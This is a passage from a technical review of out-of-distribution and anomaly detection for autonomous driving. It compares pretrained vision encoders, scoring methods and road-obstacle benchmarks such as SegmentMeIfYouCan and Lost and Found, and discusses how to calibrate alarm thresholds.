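Each cell below gives AUROC, then FPR95, which here is the share of OOD frames accepted (chance is 95%). "Cosine" is the average similarity to all reference images.

| Encoder and score | Real obstacles | Painted-in objects |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO SwinB, flow | 0.95, 16% | 0.99, 2% |
| Grounding DINO SwinB, mixture | 0.91, 32% | 0.76, 58% |
| Grounding DINO SwinB, cosine | 0.88, 47% | 0.60, 83% |
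| CLIP RN50x64, mixture | 0.94, 23% | 0.94, 53% |
| DINOv2 ViT-G, cosine | 0.90, 30% | 0.79, 73% |
| DINOv2 ViT-G, flow | 0.83, 46% | 0.86, 69% |
| ImageNet SwinB, flow | 0.86, 44% | 0.91, 53% |

A normalizing flow on features from Grounding DINO's SwinB accepted 16% of the frames with real obstacles, compared with 44% on features from a SwinB trained only on ImageNet. Keser and colleagues credit the Swin transformer's hierarchical attention, which they say a flow can exploit and simpler scores can't. But the ImageNet SwinB has the same architecture, and its AUROC rose only from 0.84 with cosine similarity to 0.86 with the flow.

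The training task is a more plausible explanation for the gain. An object detector has to represent things that fill a small part of the picture, whereas an ImageNet classifier mostly needs the main subject. The number of layers may also matter, because earlier layers keep more local detail. Keser and colleagues joined features from the last three layers of Grounding DINO's encoder but don't describe doing the same for the ImageNet version, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the gain comes from the training.

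Large-scale pretraining doesn't always help. A large vision transformer trained with ImageNet labels accepted 39% of the real obstacles using cosine similarity, while the best DINO model accepted 45%.

The best score depends on both the encoder and the test. DINOv2's largest model did better with cosine similarity than with a flow on real obstacles, but better with the flow on painted-in objects. Density estimates for this model are probably noisy because it produces 1,536 numbers per frame and Cityscapes has only 2,975 training images.

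Smaller patches should help if dilution hides the obstacles. With the mixture, reducing the patch width from 16 to 8 pixels raised AUROC on real obstacles from 0.84 to 0.87 for DINO's base model and from 0.81 to 0.82 for its small model. Keser and colleagues conclude that finer patches benefit detection, but the evidence is weak because the small model's AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.71 with cosine similarity.

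Grounding DINO's SwinB is also the slowest of the 19 encoders. It processed 16 full-resolution frames per second on an NVIDIA A40 graphics card, compared with 31 for CLIP's RN50x64 and 64 for CLIP's smallest ResNet. SwinT reached 27 frames per second and matched SwinB on real obstacles, but accepted 20% of the painted-in objects as normal. A car could also check only every second or third frame.

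### Fog, night and wet roads

The table gives FPR95 for one version of each encoder, always with a flow.

| Change in appearance | Grounding DINO SwinB | CLIP ViT-B/16 | DINO ViT-B/8 | DINOv2 ViT-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light synthetic fog | 36% | 48% | 52% | 83% |
| Strong synthetic fog | 0% | 10% | 9% | 54% |
| Synthetic lens flare | 5% | 35% | 33% | 80% |
| Synthetic drops on the lens | 0% | 12% | 0% | 35% |
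| Real fog | 8% | 7% | 35% | 46% |
| Night | 2% | 16% | 27% | 31% |
| Real rain | 35% | 25% | 58% | 58% |
| Snow | 4% | 5% | 34% | 28% |

Small changes in appearance are harder to detect. None of these encoders reliably detected light fog. With a Gaussian mixture, DINOv2's ViT-G accepted 89% of the lightly foggy frames, close to the 95% expected by chance, while CLIP's ViT-B/16 accepted 57%. The noisy density estimate can't fully explain DINOv2's weakness, because CLIP also did better with cosine similarity, which needs no covariance matrix. On strong fog, cosine similarity gave an AUROC of 0.92 for CLIP's ViT-B/16 and 0.64 for DINOv2's ViT-G.

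A more likely reason is that DINOv2's features change little when the weather changes. Two driving studies found this kind of invariance in related systems. *The Constant Eye* (2026) passed the same driving scene, rendered in several visual styles, through a frozen DINOv3 encoder and through VoVNet, an encoder from an existing driving system. In plots of the features, DINOv3's stayed consistent across styles while VoVNet's scattered. *Dino-Diffusion Modular Designs Bridge the Cross-Domain Gap in Autonomous Parking* (2025) measured the effect in an automated parking system. When the appearance of the surroundings changed, the output of a DINO encoder changed 70% less than that of an EfficientNet trained for the task, although such a comparison may depend on the scale of each network's features. Both studies treat invariance as an advantage, since a car should steer the same way in different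 light, but it is a drawback for a system meant to detect fog.

The training objective alone doesn't produce this invariance. The original DINO's training also rewards it, yet its ViT-B/8 accepted only 9% of the strongly foggy frames, compared with 48% for DINOv2's ViT-B/14. DINOv2 adds masked image modelling and a much larger training collection, which includes Cityscapes and ACDC, the two reference sets in this benchmark. Keser and colleagues reply that leaked test data can't explain their best results, which came from other encoders. The overlap may still have affected DINOv2's results, but nobody has measured in which direction.

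Model size also seems to affect how well DINOv2 detects weather. With a mixture, FPR95 on synthetic raindrops rose from 16% for the smallest model to 45%, 56% and 61% for the larger ones. With a flow, one of the two smaller models did best on six of the eight weather tests, and the largest did best only on night and real rain. The main weather table shows only the two largest models, so it understates how well DINOv2 can detect weather. A developer who wants a weather alarm shouldn't assume that a larger DINOv2 model will be better, even though larger DINOv3 models were better on everyday photographs.

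CLIP has a different pattern. A flow using features from its RN50x64 encoder accepted only 3% of snowy frames but 47% of frames with lens flare. These two results contradict Keser and colleagues' suggestion that encoders respond more to disturbances at the camera than to changes in the scene. The captions used to train CLIP may be a better explanation. People describing a photograph often mention snow and seldom mention flare, so the training favors features that represent snow.

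Their explanation fits Grounding DINO better. Grounding DINO detected all the synthetic raindrops on the lens but missed about a third of ACDC's rain images, many of which show wet roads after the rain has stopped. CLIP's RN50x64 with a support vector machine missed only 14% of the rain images. Even with a single encoder, the choice of score can greatly change how many night images are missed. With CLIP's RN50x4, cosine similarity missed 7% of them, the flow 34% and the mixture 43%.

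The ACDC weather results are the most trustworthy in the benchmark. ACDC's clear and bad-weather photographs show the same places, so a detector can't succeed by recognizing an unfamiliar street.

### What CLIP's training changes

Encoders from different families differ in architecture, size and training data. The ResNet-50 models allow a closer comparison because one was trained on ImageNet's labels and the other, which has a slightly modified design, on CLIP's captioned images. Both results in each row use a Gaussian mixture and are given as AUROC, then FPR95.

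| Test | CLIP ResNet-50 | ImageNet ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Real obstacles | 0.90, 36% | 0.76, 62% |
| Painted-in objects | 0.89, 66% | 0.84, 75% |
| Strong synthetic fog | 0.85, 47% | 0.92, 28% |
| Synthetic drops on the lens | 0.85, 43% | 0.94, 23% |

CLIP's training helped with objects but hurt with weather, so a single ranking of encoders would be misleading. CLIP was trained on image captions, which are more likely to name an object on the road than to describe a slight haze.

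The choice of score can undo this trade-off. With a flow, the two networks did about equally well on drops (16% for CLIP and 12% for ImageNet). On fog, both versions of the paper report an AUROC of 0.86 and an FPR95 of 53% for CLIP with a flow, which would put it far behind ImageNet's 25%. But the preprint's complete results list those figures under the support vector machine and give 0.94 and 23% for the flow. If the complete results are correct, CLIP's features contain information about fog that the mixture does not use.

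Keser and colleagues also compared the pretrained encoders with seven scores computed from the monitored network itself. Most did badly, with AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.77 across the four tests. The exception was GradNorm, which measures the size of the gradients that an image produces in the network. Its FPR95 was 6% on strong fog and 0% on drops, better than both ResNet-50 models in the table, but 43% on real obstacles and 94% on painted-in objects. The pretrained encoders therefore outperform GradNorm mainly at detecting objects.

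All seven baselines use the same network, DeepLabV3+ with a ResNet-50 encoder trained on Cityscapes. A stronger segmentation network might give better scores. Several of the methods were designed for classifiers with one output per image, not one per pixel, so the poor results may partly be due to how well these methods transfer to segmentation.

A detected change in the weather also may not matter. *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection* (Richards, 2026) measured how far corrupting road scenes moved CLIP's image vector and how much it changed a hazard score computed from the vector's similarity to text prompts. The relationship between the two depended strongly on the type of corruption. A distance-based alarm can therefore go off in a scene where the hazard assessment has hardly changed.

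### Obstacles or unfamiliar streets?

The best results in the benchmark come from tests that combine new objects with new surroundings. On the obstacle images of *SegmentMeIfYouCan* and on Indian roads, the selected CLIP, DINOv2 and Grounding DINO models accepted between 0% and 5% of the OOD frames. Only DINO did noticeably worse, and its ViT-B/16 accepted 26% of the Indian scenes. Keser and colleagues expected combined shifts to be easier to detect, since two shifts at once depart further from the reference data than one.

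These results are weak evidence that the detector can find obstacles. With a Gaussian mixture, DINOv2's ViT-G accepted 39% of the frames with obstacles on German streets and 0% of the *SegmentMeIfYouCan* frames. The *SegmentMeIfYouCan* obstacles cover very few pixels, so they are unlikely to be conspicuous enough to explain this gap. More likely, the detector responds to a different camera, road surface or landscape, and would flag the same roads without any obstacle. The Indian test has the same problem. If every frame from India counts as OOD, a perfect score shows that the detector can tell India from Germany. That is useful when a car leaves the region it was built for, but it doesn't help the car find hazards there.

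Lost and Found is a better test because it also shows German streets, in similar conditions to Cityscapes. Still, the ID and OOD frames come from separate collections. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) reports that Fishyscapes, a benchmark for locating unknown objects, filters the Lost and Found scenes before using them with models trained on Cityscapes. Keser and colleagues mention no such filtering.

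A simple control would be to score obstacle-free frames from the same recordings. Suppose the anomaly scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 for Cityscapes frames and 2.33 for Lost and Found frames with obstacles. The AUROC is then 0.95. If obstacle-free Lost and Found frames averaged 1.8, they would reach an AUROC of 0.90 against Cityscapes despite containing nothing to detect, and the AUROC between Lost and Found frames with and without obstacles would be only 0.65. If the obstacle-free frames averaged 0 instead, the full 0.95 would be due to the obstacles. Keser and colleagues report no such control, so their result is compatible with both cases.

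The painted-in objects avoid this problem because the street is the same as in Cityscapes. With cosine similarity, Grounding DINO's AUROC was 0.60 when only the object was new and 0.88 on Lost and Found, where the recordings also differ, so the change of street may account for part of the higher score. CLIP's RN50x64 had an AUROC of 0.93 with the painted-in objects and 0.94 on Lost and Found, so the change of street can't fully explain the results for every encoder.

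A generative model that paints objects into a scene may leave traces in texture or sharpness that real objects don't have. On these painted images, Grounding DINO's FPR95 fell from 58% with a mixture to 2% with a flow. The flow may have found a real sign of unfamiliar objects that the simpler mixture missed, or it may have found consistent traces left by the generator. One way to test this would be to have the same generator paint ordinary cars into the scenes. If the detector flagged those too, it would be detecting the painting. Neither version of the paper reports this test.

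*Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) compares new frames with a database of embeddings from scenes that the system has already handled safely. Both the normal and the anomalous scenes come from the driving simulator CARLA, so a detector cannot identify the anomalies by a change of camera or by traces of an image generator. Some of the anomalies are unknown objects, such as robots. Others are familiar objects in misleading places, such as a stop sign printed on a billboard or a truck carrying traffic lights. A detector that looks only for new objects could miss these, yet the car might brake for the billboard. However, simulated streets vary less than real ones, so a small anomaly may stand out more in simulation.

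The invariance studies and the CARLA experiments don't repeat Keser and colleagues' measurements, so the 16% on real obstacles still comes from one team. Broader comparisons have begun to appear. *A Unified Benchmark for Out of Distribution Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) criticizes earlier driving research for testing a narrow range of detectors, sometimes only those that reconstruct the image, under few OOD conditions. For obstacles, testing more detectors will help less than adding clear-road frames from the same drive.

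## Locating unknown objects on the road

An alarm for the whole frame can make a car slow down, but steering around a mattress requires locating it in the image. In anomaly segmentation, the detector gives every pixel an anomaly score, and a threshold turns the resulting map into a mask. The monitored system is usually a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes. A pixel is ID if it shows one of the 19 Cityscapes classes and OOD otherwise.

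Scoring small regions separately avoids the pooling that dilutes small objects in a whole-image vector. But it also produces about two million scores per frame, mostly for trees, buildings and clear road, and any one of them could be a false alarm.

### What the road tests measure

RoadAnomaly consists of 60 photographs from the web that show animals, debris, abandoned tyres or construction machinery near vehicles. Chan and colleagues dropped its poorer images, corrected the labels and added 68 new photographs to make the 100-image anomaly track of *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, in which the unknown objects cover between 0.5% and 40% of the image. The obstacle track has 327 images from roads in Switzerland and Germany, and its average obstacle covers only 0.1% of the image. Chan and colleagues keep the labels of both tracks private and score submissions on their own server, which makes it harder to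 tune a detector to the test than with RoadAnomaly, whose labels are public.

Many papers also use Lost and Found, the German obstacle recordings on which Keser and colleagues scored whole frames. Its original labels treat children and bicycles as anomalies even though Cityscapes contains both, so Chan and colleagues removed the images showing them from their version.

Papers on this task treat OOD pixels as the positive class, so FPR95 here is the share of normal pixels wrongly flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalous pixels. A detector with a low FPR95 can still produce a poor mask. For example, an obstacle-track image of two million pixels would contain about 2,400 obstacle pixels and 780,000 pixels of clear road. At an FPR95 of 1%, the detector would mark 2,280 obstacle pixels and 7,800 road pixels, so more than three quarters of the mask would be wrong. At 0.1%, about a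 quarter of the mask would be wrong.

Pixel counts also give more weight to large objects, so one horse near the camera can outweigh dozens of distant boxes. Chan and colleagues therefore compare whole regions too. One of their measures, positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of a predicted region that is anomalous. Their F1 score accounts for both the objects found and the false regions, and is averaged over several overlap thresholds.

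### Nearest neighbours among patch features

Early attempts to find unknown road objects by nearest neighbours did worse than most baselines. Galesso, Argus and Brox (2022), in *Far Away in the Deep Space*, showed that the choice of features was largely to blame. They trained several segmentation networks on Cityscapes, starting from ImageNet weights, and stored 100,000 feature vectors from the training images. For each patch of a new image, their score is the average Euclidean distance to the three closest stored vectors:

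distance score = (d₁ + d₂ + d₃) / 3

The combined version, cDNP, adds a second score from the network's class outputs. If l₁ to l₁₉ are the outputs for one pixel before the softmax, log(exp(l₁) + … + exp(l₁₉)) is high when at least one class has a high output, so its negative can serve as an anomaly score. Galesso, Argus and Brox enlarge the distance map to the size of the image, scale both scores to the same range using the training images, and add them. They use no outlier examples.

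Each cell gives AP, then FPR95, on RoadAnomaly.

| Encoder | Class outputs | Nearest neighbours | Both (cDNP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 28.58%, 62.98% | 27.81%, 54.72% | 33.55%, 42.14% |
| ConvNeXt-T (convolutional) | 40.04%, 59.43% | 40.89%, 40.02% | 46.74%, 41.72% |
| MiT-B2 (transformer) | 69.62%, 27.74% | 72.59%, 18.38% | 77.92%, 15.97% |
| ViT-S (transformer) | 56.39%, 34.54% | 79.47%, 19.75% | 79.78%, 18.18% |

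All four encoders started from ImageNet weights, so web-scale pretraining can't explain the transformers' lead. Galesso, Argus and Brox credit the attention heads, which split each feature vector into smaller parts. They also found that the best features were the keys, queries and values, the vectors an attention layer uses to pass information between patches. Using these instead of the layer's output improved results by roughly 20% for the ViT and 55% for MiT.

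With a larger ViT-B, cDNP reached an AP of 85.6% and an FPR95 of 9.8%, according to Galesso, Schröppel and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond*. They replaced the stored vectors with a small diffusion network, DOoD, trained on the same kind of features. It adds random noise ε to a feature vector, and the network estimates the noise as ε̂. The score is

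−(ε · ε̂) / (‖ε‖ ‖ε̂‖)

which is near −1 when the estimate points in the right direction, as it tends to for familiar features. DOoD raised AP on RoadAnomaly to 89.1% and lowered FPR95 to 8.8%, again without outlier examples.

The network has to process each vector separately. When Galesso, Schröppel and colleagues tried a standard diffusion network that also uses neighbouring patches, AP on RoadAnomaly was 67.3%, compared with 84.7% for the network that processes vectors separately. The standard network could predict the middle of an unknown object from the patches around it, so the middle looked normal.

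Patch features are coarse, which makes small obstacles harder to detect. An obstacle 16 pixels wide may occupy a single patch, or parts of four patches that mostly show road. On the anomaly track, cDNP had a higher AP than RbA, a detector that flags pixels that don't fit any known class (88.9% against 86.1%, both without outlier examples). On the obstacle track, RbA had the higher AP, with 87.9% against 72.7% for cDNP. DOoD, with a different encoder, reached only 64.3% on that track.

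### Modelling each class in DINOv2 features

Nayal, Shoeb and Güney (2024), in *A Likelihood Ratio-Based Approach to Segmenting Unknown Objects*, then replaced ImageNet features with those of DINOv2, a much more broadly trained model. They froze a base-size DINOv2 encoder and trained a decoder on Cityscapes to combine features from several layers into a vector x for every pixel. Each class k has its own Gaussian mixture, which assigns a density p(x | k) to the vector. A mixture suits a class such as "vehicle on the road" better than a single Gaussian because a parked lorry and a distant one look different. A pixel is anomalous if no class gives it a high density, so the score is −max over k of log p(x | k).

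This score needs no outlier examples, and DINOv2 improved it. On RoadAnomaly, AP was 64.77% with DINOv2, 50.71% with CLIP and 32.34% with a Swin transformer trained on labels. The Swin network segmented the known classes better than the CLIP network did, so accuracy on ordinary streets was again a poor predictor of detection. The DINOv2 result was still well below the 79.78% that cDNP reached with a small transformer pretrained on ImageNet. On the Fishyscapes version of Lost and Found, the DINOv2 score had an AP of 15.00% and an FPR95 of 40.70%.

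PixOOD, by Vojíř, Šochman and Matas (2024), also models the ID data in DINOv2 features and uses no outlier examples. *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios*, by Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues (2024), reports an AP of 85.07% and an FPR95 of 4.46% for PixOOD on Chan and colleagues' version of Lost and Found. Nayal, Shoeb and Güney note that it falls well behind detectors trained with outlier examples on *SegmentMeIfYouCan*. PixOOD and the DINOv2 mixtures can't be ranked by their Lost and Found results, because those results come from versions of the benchmark that evaluate different parts of the image.

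### Comparing known content with pasted outliers

A low density can mean that a pixel shows an unknown object or an ordinary thing in an unusual state. Suppose a patch of wet road has a log density of −60 under the known classes, and a deer has −50. Density alone ranks the road as more anomalous. If a second model, fitted to unrelated objects, gives the road −90 and the deer −40, the log-likelihood ratios are −90 + 60 = −30 for the road and −40 + 50 = 10 for the deer, so the ratio ranks the deer as more anomalous.

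Nayal, Shoeb and Güney get their second model by cutting objects out of COCO, a collection of labelled everyday photographs, and pasting them into Cityscapes images. They freeze the whole segmentation network and train a small module on top of the DINOv2 features. It has 788,000 parameters, less than 1% of the network's size, and outputs one likelihood for pasted objects and one for known content in general. With F_k as the segmentation network's log density for class k, the score is

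log p_out(x) − log p_in(x) − max over k of F_k(x)

Subtracting both ID terms amounts to multiplying two probabilities as if they were independent. They can't really be independent, because they come from the same encoder and the same street scenes, but the sum works well in practice.

Each cell gives AP, then FPR95.

| Encoder | RoadAnomaly, known classes only | RoadAnomaly, ratio | Lost and Found, known classes only | Lost and Found, ratio |
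|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 32.34%, 56.53% | 65.42%, 27.96% | 5.51%, 69.16% | 43.53%, 18.88% |
| CLIP | 50.71%, 34.72% | 87.84%, 10.81% | 13.28%, 38.70% | 55.84%, 4.12% |
| DINOv2 | 64.77%, 28.25% | 92.86%, 8.95% | 15.00%, 40.70% | 79.02%, 1.62% |

The outlier examples account for most of the gain. With DINOv2, the pasted-object likelihood alone had an AP of 88.54% on RoadAnomaly. The full ratio added about four points there and raised AP on Lost and Found from 63.53% to 79.02%. A version that replaces both mixtures with linear classifiers did better on SegmentMeIfYouCan, with an AP of 95.6% and an FPR95 of 4.7% on the anomaly track, and 94.4% and 0.1% on the obstacle track.

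Nayal, Shoeb and Güney also put DINOv2 into PEBAL, an older detector that trains with outlier examples. PEBAL's AP on RoadAnomaly rose from 45.10% to 92.98%, as good as their own method's. On Lost and Found, its AP fell from 58.81% to 51.11%, and the same change lowered RbA's from 70.81% to 49.78%. So DINOv2 with outlier examples finds large unknown objects with more than one scoring method, but detecting small obstacles still depends on how the detector uses the features.

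Galesso, Argus and Brox object on principle to training with outlier examples, because an object type that the detector has trained on is no longer fully unknown. The objection seems partly justified here, since COCO includes several kinds of animal and RoadAnomaly contains many animals. A detector that has learned to flag pasted cows may detect real cows without getting any better at detecting a fallen roof box. Repeating the training without the animal cut-outs would show how much of the gain depends on this overlap. Nayal, Shoeb and Güney list the choice of outlier collection as future work.

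Pasted objects also differ from real ones in their edges, lighting and position. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) addresses this mismatch by including feature uncertainty in the likelihood ratio, aiming to reduce false detections.

### Prototypes and object masks

A developer who wants to avoid training altogether can describe each known class by a few examples. Sinhamahapatra, Schwaiger and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Dino*, pass street images through a small frozen DINOv2. For each Cityscapes class they take up to 20 labelled objects and average the patch vectors inside each object's outline to get one prototype per object. A new patch gets the class of its most similar prototype by cosine similarity. Patches with a low similarity v to every prototype are anomalous:

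score = 1 − (v − v_min) / (v_max − v_min)

This method, PROWL, had an AP of 45.98% and an FPR95 of 26.58% on the anomaly images, but it flagged many background pixels. A second step therefore runs CutLER, a model trained on unlabelled ImageNet photographs to outline objects of any kind, and flags each outlined object whose pixels are mostly anomalous. This raised AP to 75.25% and lowered FPR95 to 1.75%. On the obstacle images, AP rose from 11.10% to 73.53% and FPR95 fell from 46.97% to 5.58%.

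These results look better than they are. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues could compute them only on the labelled sample images of *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, apparently ten for the anomaly track and 30 for the obstacle track, because the other labels are private. The cDNP result they use for comparison comes from the 60 RoadAnomaly images. They also measure the false positive rate at 95% detection, or at a method's highest detection rate if it never reaches 95%. If CutLER misses an object, its false positive rate may therefore be measured at a lower detection rate, which is easier.

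The score has another problem if v_min and v_max come from the same image, as the formula suggests. The least familiar patch of every image then scores 1, even on an empty road, so a car would get an alarm in every frame. Tests on the anomaly track can't reveal this problem because every image in it contains at least one unknown object.

### Scoring whole segments

Thresholding a map of pixel scores often breaks an obstacle into fragments and leaves stray specks elsewhere. Shoeb and colleagues instead score whole segments, using the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines whatever lies at a given point. They place a regular grid of points over the image and discard outlines that are duplicate, poor or off the road. For each remaining segment, they take a vector of 2,048 numbers from SAM's mask decoder.

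The detector then compares each segment with 10,000 stored segments of clear road and 10,000 of obstacles. It marks a segment as an obstacle if its average cosine similarity to the five nearest obstacle segments is at least as high as to the five nearest road segments. The stored segments come from an internal collection of real, labelled obstacles filmed from a test vehicle. These resemble the test objects more closely than COCO cut-outs do, so this method has more prior information than the others.

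| Test and method | AP | FPR95 | PPV | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle track, SAM segments | 92.0% | 0.20% | 81.9% | 78.4% |
| Obstacle track, DINOv2 likelihood ratio | 94.4% | 0.10% | 76.8% | 67.2% |
| Lost and Found, SAM segments | 83.70% | – | 95.90% | 72.60% |
| Lost and Found, PixOOD | 85.07% | 4.46% | 78.47% | 44.41% |

The segments give cleaner objects but slightly worse pixel scores. Lost and Found has no FPR95 because SAM left more than 5% of the obstacles without an outline of their own, and the detector treats anything without an outline as road. A small box can fall between two grid points, and later scoring cannot recover it. Shoeb and colleagues consider placing points only where another model is uncertain, but then the detector would inherit that model's mistakes.

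### Why a strong backbone is not enough

*Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation with Foundation Models* (Nayal, Salloum and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a large encoder can locate unknown objects with very little added. It uses InternImage, a convolutional foundation model, with a decoder, both already fine-tuned on Cityscapes. For each image, K-means clustering sorts the features from the encoder's third stage into five groups. The method takes the highest class output at each pixel as the network's confidence and treats pixels below a fixed value as uncertain. If more than 30% of a group's pixels are uncertain, it flags the whole group.

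The version with 256 million parameters reached an AP of 50.02% and an FPR95 of 61.55% on RoadAnomaly, and the version with 128 million reached 37.30% and 70.38%. The same comparison lists cDNP at 85.60% and 9.80%, and OoDDINO, a 2025 detector, at 95.21% and 2.11%.

| Method | Features | Outlier examples | AP, FPR95 on RoadAnomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternImage clustering | Foundation model fine-tuned on Cityscapes | None | 50.02%, 61.55% |
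| DINOv2 class mixtures | Frozen, with a Cityscapes decoder | None | 64.77%, 28.25% |
| cDNP | Transformer trained on Cityscapes | None | 85.60%, 9.80% |
| DOoD | Transformer trained on Cityscapes | None | 89.10%, 8.80% |
| DINOv2 likelihood ratio | Frozen, with a Cityscapes decoder | COCO cut-outs | 92.86%, 8.95% |
| OoDDINO on RbA | Segmentation network and Grounding DINO | RbA's outliers and synthetic anomalies | 95.21%, 2.11% |

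The clustering compares the patches of one image only with each other, not with typical street scenes, so a shop front can stand out as much as a sheep. The method uses Cityscapes only through the network's confidence, which also drops on harmless things. Flagging whole groups then enlarges these errors. If 31,000 of the 100,000 pixels in a group of foliage are uncertain, the method flags the other 69,000 too. It may also miss a small obstacle, which is unlikely to get its own group when there are only five.

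cDNP adds that missing record, which consists of 100,000 vectors from ordinary streets. Nayal, Salloum and colleagues describe both methods as training-free, which here means only that neither needs further training once the segmentation network is trained.

*OoDDINO* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) adds object detection to an existing anomaly detector, either RbA or RPL, both of which had already learned from outlier examples. The existing detector produces an anomaly map, and Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text prompt, draws boxes around suspected anomalies. Liu and colleagues train Grounding DINO on synthetic anomalies and also give it the predicted classes and two maps of the segmentation network's uncertainty. Another network sets one anomaly threshold inside the boxes and another outside, so a pixel on a suspected object can count as anomalous even when a pixel with the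 same score in a hedge does not.

Their tests on RoadAnomaly with RPL separate the contributions:

| Version | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| RPL alone | 71.60% | 17.74% |
| With plain Grounding DINO boxes | 63.33% | 28.50% |
| With plain boxes and two thresholds | 76.60% | 12.58% |
| With boxes that use the uncertainty maps | 85.11% | 9.58% |
| Full OoDDINO | 87.13% | 4.78% |

The plain boxes made RPL worse, although Grounding DINO is a large pretrained model and its encoder did best on real obstacles in Keser and colleagues' whole-frame tests. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited ability to find anomalous objects. A prompt has to describe what to look for, which is difficult when the object is unknown. The uncertainty maps mark places where the known classes fit badly, so the search no longer depends on the prompt alone.

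OoDDINO's lead is less clear on *SegmentMeIfYouCan*. With RbA, it raised F1 on the obstacle track from 60.9% to 89.9% and cut FPR95 from 0.5% to 0.05%. On the anomaly track, FPR95 improved from 11.6% to 7.7%, but AP fell from 90.9% to 85.6%. Sixty public images are also a small sample for ranking detectors. In the comparison by Galesso, Schröppel and colleagues, JSRNet, which models the road surface, has an AP of 94.4% on RoadAnomaly and 33.6% on the anomaly track. Since the anomaly track grew out of RoadAnomaly, a gap that large suggests either that the two scores cover different regions of the image or that success on one set is a poor predictor of success on the other.

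### Harmless background and unusual vehicles

Comparing two versions of Lost and Found gives an estimate of how many false alarms come from the background. The Fishyscapes version counts normal pixels across about 81% of the image, while Chan and colleagues' version counts only those on the road, about 15%. With the same encoder, DOoD had an FPR95 of 27.7% on the first and 3.7% on the second. NFlowJS, another detector, went from 9.0% to 0.7%. The comparison isn't exact because the versions use different selections of frames, but the obstacles come from the same recordings. The simplest explanation is that most of the falsely flagged pixels lay beside or above the road.

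A car could ignore many of those alarms by checking only the road ahead, but it would then also ignore a deer on the verge. The test rules also leave some alarms uncounted. On the obstacle track, about 61% of each image lies outside the evaluated area. On the anomaly track, Chan and colleagues exclude mountains, water and street lights, which fit no Cityscapes class but aren't hazards, so a detector isn't penalized for flagging them.

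Sinhamahapatra and colleagues also tested PROWL on railway scenes with six known classes. It flagged plants and buildings because neither was on the list, and the overlap between its mask and the true objects (intersection over union) was only 8.01%. Adding CutLER's outlines raised the overlap to 83.29%, since the system could then discard anything that didn't look like a separate object. At sea, where everything except water and sky counts as an obstacle, PROWL reached 62.35% without CutLER's outlines. The features were the same in both settings, so much of the railway failure came from the incomplete list of known classes.

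Some detectors get a similar benefit from a fixed rule. Mask2Anomaly suppresses the scores of background classes other than road, and its AP on RoadAnomaly is 79.7%. On ADE-OoD, a set of varied indoor and outdoor scenes from Galesso, Schröppel and colleagues, its AP is 18.23%, compared with 62.35% for cDNP. The rule relies on knowledge about streets, which is reasonable in a car, but the benefit it gives shouldn't count as evidence that the features recognise unknown objects.

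Weather is another source of harmless change. The obstacle track has 85 extra images of night scenes and extreme weather such as snowstorms, but Chan and colleagues left them out of their numerical experiments because they differ so much from the rest. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) introduces ComsAmy, a benchmark that combines varied weather, complicated traffic and many kinds of anomaly. It criticises older tests for staying too close to Cityscapes.

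An unusual vehicle causes the opposite error. A tractor shares its wheels, windows and position on the road with a truck, so its patches can lie close to stored truck patches and get a high density under the truck class. This is a near shift within the scene, whereas a horse differs from all 19 classes. The main results average over object types, so they don't show how much worse detectors do on tractors than on horses.

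FPR95 can even make such misses look like background errors. Suppose horses make up 90% of the anomalous pixels and all score above 0.8, while tractors make up the other 10% and have scores spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.4. Catching 95% of the anomalous pixels requires lowering the threshold to 0.3, which catches half of the tractor pixels. Foliage that scores 0.35 then counts as a false alarm, although it would not at a threshold of 0.8. The published FPR95 is therefore higher because the tractors score low, even though the false alarms it counts are on foliage.

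RbA had the highest AP of the six methods tested on ADE-OoD, at 66.82%, but its FPR95 was 82.42%. Galesso, Schröppel and colleagues observed that RbA gives smooth scores within an object but sometimes misses an object completely. This may explain the high FPR95, because if the missed objects contain more than 5% of the anomalous pixels, the threshold must drop until most of the normal image is flagged too. Reporting the detection rate for each object type at one fixed threshold, along with false alarms on road, vegetation and buildings, would separate these false alarms from missed objects.

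## Setting the alarm threshold and testing the detector

AUROC and AP describe a detector's ranking over all thresholds, but a working alarm needs one threshold λ, chosen before the first unfamiliar image arrives. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, point out that developers rarely have enough labelled OOD examples to choose it well. Chan and colleagues compute the object-level results of their obstacle track at the threshold with the best pixel-level F1 on the labelled test images, which a carmaker could not do on the road. Shoeb and colleagues add that results computed this way don't show that some detectors work only within a narrow range of thresholds.

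### Choosing a threshold from ID images

A developer can set the threshold λ without any OOD images by dividing the ID images into three groups: one to fit the detector, one to set λ and one to check the false-alarm rate. If the second group has 199 images, the developer sorts their anomaly scores from lowest to highest and sets λ at the 190th. A new ID image's score is equally likely to land in any of the 200 positions among these scores, and 10 of those positions lie above λ, so the image has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm.

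That 5% false-alarm rate is an average over many possible draws of 199 images. For any one draw, the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 8%. With about 2,000 images, the range narrows to roughly 4% to 6%. A stricter threshold needs more images, because at a 1% false-alarm rate only two of 200 scores determine λ.

The calculation also assumes that the reserved images are as new to the detector as future images will be. A random split by image breaks this assumption. If a patient has two chest X-rays, one in the fitting group and one in the reserved group, the reserved one has a near copy among the stored vectors and gets a very low nearest-neighbour score. The threshold is then too low, and the detector raises too many alarms on new patients. The developer should therefore reserve whole patients or whole drives, and whole sites if the detector will run in hospitals that supplied no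 data.

Leaving out one site at a time shows how much the false-alarm rate varies between sites. The same check works for scanner settings. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan tested CT reconstruction kernels and found that the variation can be large.

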